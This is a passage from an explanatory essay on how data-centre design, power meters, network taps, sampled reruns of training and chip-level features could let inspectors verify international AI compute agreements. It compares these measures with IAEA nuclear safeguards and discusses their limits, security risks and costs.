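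### Cables and racks

Training leaves a clearer trace in the network, because the chips have to keep combining their results. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developers update them every 10 seconds. If each update takes 2 bytes per weight, two halls training the model together must exchange about 2 terabytes per update. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second would need 160 seconds to do this, so each update would take at least 16 times as long.

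A designer could make a data centre easier to inspect by connecting its halls with a few cables of known capacity, laid in open trays, so that inspectors can see how many chips could work together efficiently. But a technician can move a network cable in a minute, unlike the pipes that inspectors traced at Rokkasho, so the connection points would also need seals or cameras.

Software can weaken this barrier. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual. If that worked equally well in the example, the halls would exchange updates once every 5,000 seconds, and a 160-second transfer would hardly slow training. A building that limits communication between groups of chips may therefore become less effective at keeping them from training a model together as training methods improve.

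Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, so that a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. They could reveal a run that the power meters did not detect. Baker and colleagues think some versions could work with existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Both taps and meters need protection. Sealed racks could provide it, but technicians would have to open them far more often than operators open a reactor core. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, if 5% needed replacing each year, technicians would have to open racks to replace about 27 chips a day. The owner could leave failed chips in place until a scheduled opening, which would require some spare hardware, or let technicians work under cameras. Either choice affects how many racks the building needs and where people can walk, so the designer has to know early which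 one the owner will use.

### Running part of the work again

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a sample of it. Suppose a developer used 20,000 chips for 90 days and saved its progress at 10,000 points. If it had faked 1% of the intervals between those points, inspectors who reran 228 intervals chosen at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one fake. That is 2.3% of the work, or about 460 chips for 90 days. Saving progress more often would reduce the work needed, because each interval would be shorter.

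Both sides need to trust the computers used for this. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters under joint physical protection, where inspectors could check the work without taking the model away. Rokkasho's on-site laboratory serves a similar purpose for samples of plutonium solution.

Rerunning a declared computation may not reproduce the recorded result exactly, even if the record is true, because chips that add many numbers in parallel may round them differently each time. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, but not enough to hide a fake. A developer might also prepare data or code to make a false record look right. Even a perfect match only shows that the declared run took place, so inspectors still need logs, taps or meters to rule out a second run on the same site.

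### A layout against thieves

Security planners would worry instead that outsiders might steal the finished model. Its trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, would fit on a storage device small enough to carry in a bag. By contrast, a thief at the HTR-PM pebble-bed reactor would need to take about 17 tonnes of spent fuel to obtain 8 kg of plutonium.

As at a reactor, the planners would decide which attackers to plan for and put the most sensitive equipment behind several barriers. For a data centre, the connection to the outside world is one of the main barriers:

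| Outgoing capacity | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 18.5 days |

Text answers use little network capacity, so a site that mainly serves text could restrict its outgoing traffic far more than one that sends out video. This would slow the theft of data over the network but, like the delay from walls and doors, it helps only after an alarm. It does nothing to stop an employee from carrying data out in a bag. Preventing that requires locked racks, searches at the door and a rule that nobody works alone near the storage.

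Inspection equipment can weaken this protection. A network tap has access to the data a thief would want, so Baker and colleagues propose vetting the taps extensively and limiting what they can do. A designer could put the taps in a locked room inside the most secure zone, with an outgoing line that has only enough capacity to send the results.

### Sites that nobody declared

None of this equipment would help at a hidden data centre. At Colossus's power per chip, 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts. An investigator might notice that demand in electricity records or see the cooling equipment in satellite images. A few hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be much harder to find.

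Baker and colleagues would add three sources of evidence that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these soon because they don't require new chips, but their effectiveness is uncertain. A whistleblower programme works better when a secret project needs many people and some of them are unhappy about it. These sources would complement meters and logs, much as a camera backs up a seal.

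### Where the nuclear comparison fails

If a camera over a spent fuel pool fails for a night, inspectors can measure the fuel again because plutonium does not disappear. But if monitoring in a data centre fails for a week, no later measurement will show what the chips did. Shavit's snapshots are meant to leave a record of the computation, but whoever controls the snapshots controls the evidence. Continuity of knowledge therefore matters more in a data centre than at a reactor, and inspectors have fewer ways to restore it.

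An even bigger difference is that a model can be copied without removing the original, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it would for a fuel assembly missing from a storage pool. Shavit acknowledges that a forbidden model's weights could spread undetectably and run on consumer GPUs. Inspection therefore has to work during training. After that, the model is more like a weapon design than like plutonium, and the IAEA accounts for nuclear material but does not try to count copies of designs.

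A chip can also be switched in seconds from running a model for customers to training a new one. Large training runs still take time, which gives inspectors some warning, but the more chips a state controls, the less warning they get. The run that took 90 days on 6,600 chips would take about 3 days on all 200,000. By comparison, the IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components takes one to three months. A government that openly left an AI agreement could finish a sizeable run before other governments had agreed on a response.

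Nobody has found an AI equivalent of the significant quantity either. The IAEA can use 8 kg for plutonium because the physics of an explosion does not change, but the computation needed for a dangerous model falls as developers find better methods. Shavit noted in 2023 that researchers could not reliably predict a model's capabilities from its size. Baker and colleagues leave open which technical limits would achieve a government's aims. Inspectors might therefore verify that developers were keeping to a limit even after models below it had become dangerous.

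### Replacing the old chips

AI hardware is much easier to change than a reactor in one respect, because new chips soon make up most of the total computing capacity. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing steadily at that rate, the total stock will grow at the same rate. If every chip sold from today also had a verification feature, the older chips would make up 1/2.5, or 40%, of the capacity after one year and 1/2.5², or 16%, after two.

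Capacity did grow by about this much recently. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, which would leave the older chips with 38% after a year. But growth was about sixfold in 2023 and has since slowed, so the table includes a slower case, and an invented reactor fleet that grows by 2% a year:

| Time after the change | Older chips, 2.5-fold growth | Older chips, 1.5-fold growth | Older reactors, 2% growth |
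|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| 2 years | 16% | 44% | 96% |
| 5 years | 1% | 13% | 91% |

(All three columns ignore retirements, which would reduce the older share further.)

Reactors run for decades, so a safeguards feature left out of the design may never be added, or may need a retrofit like Canada's. A government that failed to get inspection features into one generation of chips could try again with the next.

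But these percentages understate the problem, because the older chips keep working and their share falls only as the total grows. After two years they would provide 16% of a total capacity 6.25 times as large, which equals the whole world's capacity at the start. Anyone who gathered enough of them could still train any model that was possible then. The feature would mainly help with models that need more computing than the old chips can provide.

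About 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If Chinese manufacturers did not adopt the feature, the world average would be a poor guide to the share in China. The first year also cannot begin until engineers have designed, tested and manufactured the feature.

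A data centre's owner may replace the chips several times while the halls, power supply and cable routes stay the same. It could therefore be worth including separate meters for each hall, a secure room for inspectors' computers and space for network taps before anyone has agreed on a chip standard. The IAEA gives reactor designers similar advice about spare rooms and cable passages.

### Privacy, security and cost

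The strength of privacy objections depends on what information leaves the site. A location reply reveals very little, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the method it favours would not enable government surveillance. A complete record of a company's training would reveal its most valuable secrets if it leaked. Shavit's fingerprints reduce that risk because inspectors see the underlying weights only through a secure check, if at all. Shavit would also exempt small-scale computing, as would Baker and colleagues. That exemption depends on political decisions as well as technical ones, since a later government could use the same equipment to inspect smaller users.

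Every added device raises security objections, but some are riskier than others. A power meter outside the rack has no access to the model, whereas a network tap or firmware that copies weights does. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have not been built or tested under attack, and they expect skilled cheats to get round the chip and sensor layers until research has progressed substantially. They want companies and intelligence agencies to try to break the designs first. Requiring the designs on every chip before that testing would be reckless.

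There is no good estimate of the cost. The IAEA's figure for a nuclear power plant, 0.1% of the capital cost, would come to $7 million for Colossus, or $35 per chip. That might pay for meters and cable trays, but probably not for a new processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. Delay could cost more than equipment. If the owner wrote off the $7 billion of hardware over five years, each idle day would cost $3.8 million, so two days of inspection with the chips switched off would cost more than the $7 million.

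Chip vendors might benefit from designing for inspection, as Westinghouse hopes to with its microreactor. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, partly because it cannot tell how buyers would use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying the use of exported chips could let companies sell more while protecting national security. Location checks alone would not justify relaxing the restrictions much, because a buyer could use a chip for a forbidden purpose without moving it.
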